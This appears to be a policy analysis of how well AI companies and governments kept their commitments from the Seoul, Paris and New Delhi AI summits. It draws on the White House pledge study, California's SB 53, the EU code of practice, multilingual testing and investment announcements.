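The most thorough study of voluntary AI commitments covers a pledge that companies made to the White House from July 2023 onwards. The study is also relevant to Seoul because the Seoul text repeats the pledge's eight promises almost item by item in a paragraph on best practices. Nine of the original Seoul signatories had already made these promises to the White House.

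In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in the 2025 proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored sixteen companies on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The disagreements arose mostly because the promises were vague.

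OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%. Apple, which joined a year after the first signatories, scored lowest with 13.3%. The average was a little over 50%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The article gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but the individual results support 17%. Three companies met two of the three criteria and the other two appear to have met one each, for a total of 8 out of a possible 48.

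The highest average, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies got the points automatically because they made no models that generate either. The other eight averaged 83.9%.

The method can't distinguish a company that does nothing from one that does the work but doesn't disclose it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and that publishing every security measure would help thieves. They suggest that companies report, six months after signing, what they did for each promise and whether they would have done it anyway. Such a report would take little effort to write and would make the hardest step of the method much easier.

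### Where pledges have become duties

Part of the Seoul pledge is now law in California. As quoted by METR, Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The words "comply with" matter most, because a developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law as well as a promise. But the developer still writes the framework and chooses the thresholds, so the law may do little about a weak framework.

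The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter normal limit of 72 hours. The Seoul pledge only asked companies to "work toward information sharing".

The AI Act's duties on the most capable models are now enforceable in the EU, and companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to show that they comply. Companies that follow the code are meant to set measurable risk tiers, which would address one of the main complaints about the Seoul frameworks.

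According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral AI signed all of Europe's code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Mistral had accepted the code but had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. Meta had published a framework, and it is still subject to the Act despite refusing the code.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers what SB 53 and other rules require. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's promise to pause unilaterally. If its competitors also dropped such promises, the legal minimum would matter more than any pledge they had made at a summit.

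Some companies may prefer a law to a growing number of pledges. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reported from the Paris summit that speakers complained that overlapping voluntary reports created extra work for developers and produced patchy results. One of the speakers was from Cohere, which had signed the Seoul pledge.

### The New Delhi commitments are not due yet

The thirteen companies that signed the New Delhi pledge promised usage data and better testing in underrepresented languages. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the week by the consultancy The Asia Group, gives the next summit as the deadline for the usage data. That summit is in June 2027, so no company can have missed the deadline as of December 2026.

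Anthropic will easily meet the pledge on usage data. It launched its Economic Index, which analyses millions of anonymised conversations, in February 2025, a year before the summit, and had published six editions by July 2026. As with its safety framework, the summit will deserve little credit for Anthropic's full compliance. The other twelve companies are a better test of the summit's influence, especially any that had not published such data before.

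The pledge doesn't specify how detailed the information must be. India's IT ministry wants the information to support policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. A labour ministry would need figures by country and occupation, in the same categories for every company. A short press release about popular uses might satisfy the pledge's wording but would be of no use to the ministry. Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* similarly calls for standardised monitoring.

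The promise on languages was more novel. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy. Its weakness is that companies agreed to evaluate their models only "on a subset of languages and cultural contexts", which can be very small. A company that tested its model in Hindi and Swahili could say it had kept its word, although neither is among the most neglected languages.

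Much of the work remained unfinished in July. Most multilingual safety benchmarks covered only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The forum is an industry association whose members include six of the companies that made the New Delhi promise. The companies had had only five months by then, so the figure is best used as a baseline for measuring progress.

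Companies are expected to report their progress through the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, publishes their answers. The clearest change so far is in the questionnaire they fill in. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* now has a box for multilingual testing, with a note that it reflects the New Delhi commitment. The form also asks how companies set thresholds for severe risk and refers to the Seoul pledge. An outside body will therefore keep asking about both pledges after the summit hosts have turned to other work.

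But a company can easily tick a box, and filling in the form is also voluntary. Brookings found that the first round's flexible format made companies hard to compare. Meta, which made the New Delhi commitments, had not submitted a report by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### The Commons and the Charter

The governments' initiatives are harder to check than the companies' promises. The Global AI Impact Commons is a platform for sharing successful uses of AI so that other countries can copy them. It had plenty of possible material from the start, since the Indian government released collections of 170 examples, from health to farming, during the summit. In April the Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether the Commons would help countries learn from one another or become another well-meant project that few people use.

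It would be better to count the clinics or ministries that copied a project from another country, and to check whether it worked there, because the number of examples on the platform doesn't measure adoption or success. A crop-disease app that succeeds in Maharashtra may fail in Malawi because farmers there have different phones, crops and languages.

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI has the same problem, but more severely. The Asia Group writes that the Charter commits nations to expand affordable access to basic AI resources, but the declaration gives no date for improving access, so the Charter's 25 endorsers have no deadline to meet. A government could make its endorsement checkable by announcing how many hours of computing it will provide to universities, at what price and by when.

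A smaller project, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, got further. It was only a plan before the summit, but fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched it during the summit week. Its published research will show whether it lasts.

| Outcome | Deadline | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data on how people use AI | June 2027 | Six editions from Anthropic, which began before the summit |
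| Testing in more languages | Progress expected by June 2027 | New question in the OECD's form; most safety benchmarks still cover 10–20 languages |
| Global AI Impact Commons | None | Launched; 170 Indian examples available to share |
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | None | 25 endorsements |
| Global South research network | None | Launched by 15 institutions |

### What the $200 billion consists of

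Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over the next two years, Nolan reported. Two Indian companies alone announced slightly more than that, but over much longer periods.

| Announcement | Amount | Period | New in New Delhi? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and Jio | $110 billion | Seven years | Yes |
| Adani | $100 billion | By 2035 | Yes, though it builds on existing projects |
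| Microsoft, for the whole Global South | $50 billion | By 2030 | No |
| Google's hub in Visakhapatnam | $15 billion | – | No |
| Blackstone and partners, in the cloud company Neysa | $0.6 billion | One investment | Yes |

If Reliance spent its $110 billion evenly over seven years, it would spend about $31 billion in two years. Adani, which has roughly ten years, would spend about $20 billion in two years at an even pace. The combined $51 billion is around a quarter of the minister's figure, so other investors would have to supply about $150 billion in the same two years to reach it. Companies rarely spend evenly on data centres, so the real amounts could be well above or below these estimates.

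Some of the large investment pledges also predated the summit. The Asia Group describes Microsoft's $50 billion as an earlier commitment, and Microsoft had promised to invest $17.5 billion in India the year before. Google restated its plans for Visakhapatnam. Adani's project builds on existing partnerships with Google and Microsoft, so adding up all the announcements may count some buildings twice.

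Even the new investment might have happened without the summit. Reliance and Adani want to sell computing power in a fast-growing market, and a week when dozens of world leaders are gathered is a good time to announce their investments. The summit may have helped some deals by bringing investors together, but we can't tell how many from the size of the announcements.

Reliance said it would bring 120 megawatts of data centre capacity into service in 2026, so that more modest part of its plan falls due this month. A seven-year spending plan is hard to check in its first year, but electricity use and satellite pictures can show whether a data centre is running.

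### Why large totals say little

Counts of signatories have a similar weakness, because they still include companies that fail to deliver. The Seoul pledge grew from sixteen companies to twenty, but only twelve had published a framework by December 2025. 01.AI and Minimax, for example, signed but had not published one.

The Asia Group presents the 89 endorsers it counts for the New Delhi summit text as an improvement on 60 for Paris, but the New Delhi text was easier to sign. The count would mean more if the text were the same at each summit, or if signing required governments to do something, such as contribute to a shared computing fund.

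Investment totals mostly measure expected profit. A data centre in India might serve local hospitals or run models for customers in California. Neither its size nor its cost shows whether Indians have gained any say in how companies develop AI.

### Do crowded summits produce governance?

Chatham House criticized the format midway through the New Delhi week, before India released the declaration. It argued that the summit had too many participants and agendas to produce a meaningful agreement on governance. It said experts and regional groups should work out solutions in smaller meetings, then use the large ones to win wider support.

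Its prediction for New Delhi was right. The summit's defenders can reply that earlier meetings led to the safety institutes, the companies' safety frameworks and the International AI Safety Report. These are substantial results for voluntary meetings, but the summits don't deserve equal credit for all three.

The case is strongest for the scientific report, because governments commissioned it at Bletchley Park when no similar body was doing the work. The UN's panel came more than two years later.

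The evidence that the summits created the AI safety institutes is mixed. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* treats the British and American institutes as products of Bletchley Park, and both governments announced them there. But Britain's grew out of a taskforce the government had set up months earlier, and it might well have become permanent without the summit. In a Seoul text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, governments "commend the collective work" of creating such institutes, which was already under way. The summits probably did more to connect the institutes, through the network governments agreed on in Seoul, than to create the first ones.

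Three companies had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, which helped spread them to as many as ten of the original signatories. Two jurisdictions with large markets then made parts of these frameworks compulsory. The voluntary frameworks gave lawmakers something to copy, although they might have passed laws without them.

All three results come from the two smallest summits, which seems to support Chatham House. But Bletchley Park and Seoul also focused most on safety, so it's not surprising that they produced more on it. In New Delhi, officials had finished the text before the crowd arrived, so the crowd can't have harmed the negotiations. Small meetings also have drawbacks. More than 100 organisations signed an open letter calling Bletchley Park "a missed opportunity", partly because it left out people whom AI affects directly.

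Chatham House's best example of a smaller venue, the International AI Safety Report, exists because a summit commissioned it. This suggests that the two views can be reconciled if leaders use a summit to start a body with its own staff or to set a deadline, and the detailed work happens elsewhere. Chatham House accepts something close to this when it says that an imperfect summit is better than none. The expert meetings it recommends instead are also largely untested, since they have not yet produced binding rules.

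Some observers hoped the New Delhi summit would start a longer process. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. In *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), DFRLab expected the UN dialogue to determine whether the summit's principles became enforceable standards. The dialogue met in July and adopted nothing binding.

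The path from Seoul to California is more encouraging for Russell's hope because it started with a promise that had a deadline and a document that outsiders could read. New Delhi's promise on usage data also has a deadline, so Switzerland could ask the thirteen companies to publish their figures and a list of the languages they have tested a month before the Geneva summit. Researchers would then have time to check both before anyone signs a new pledge.
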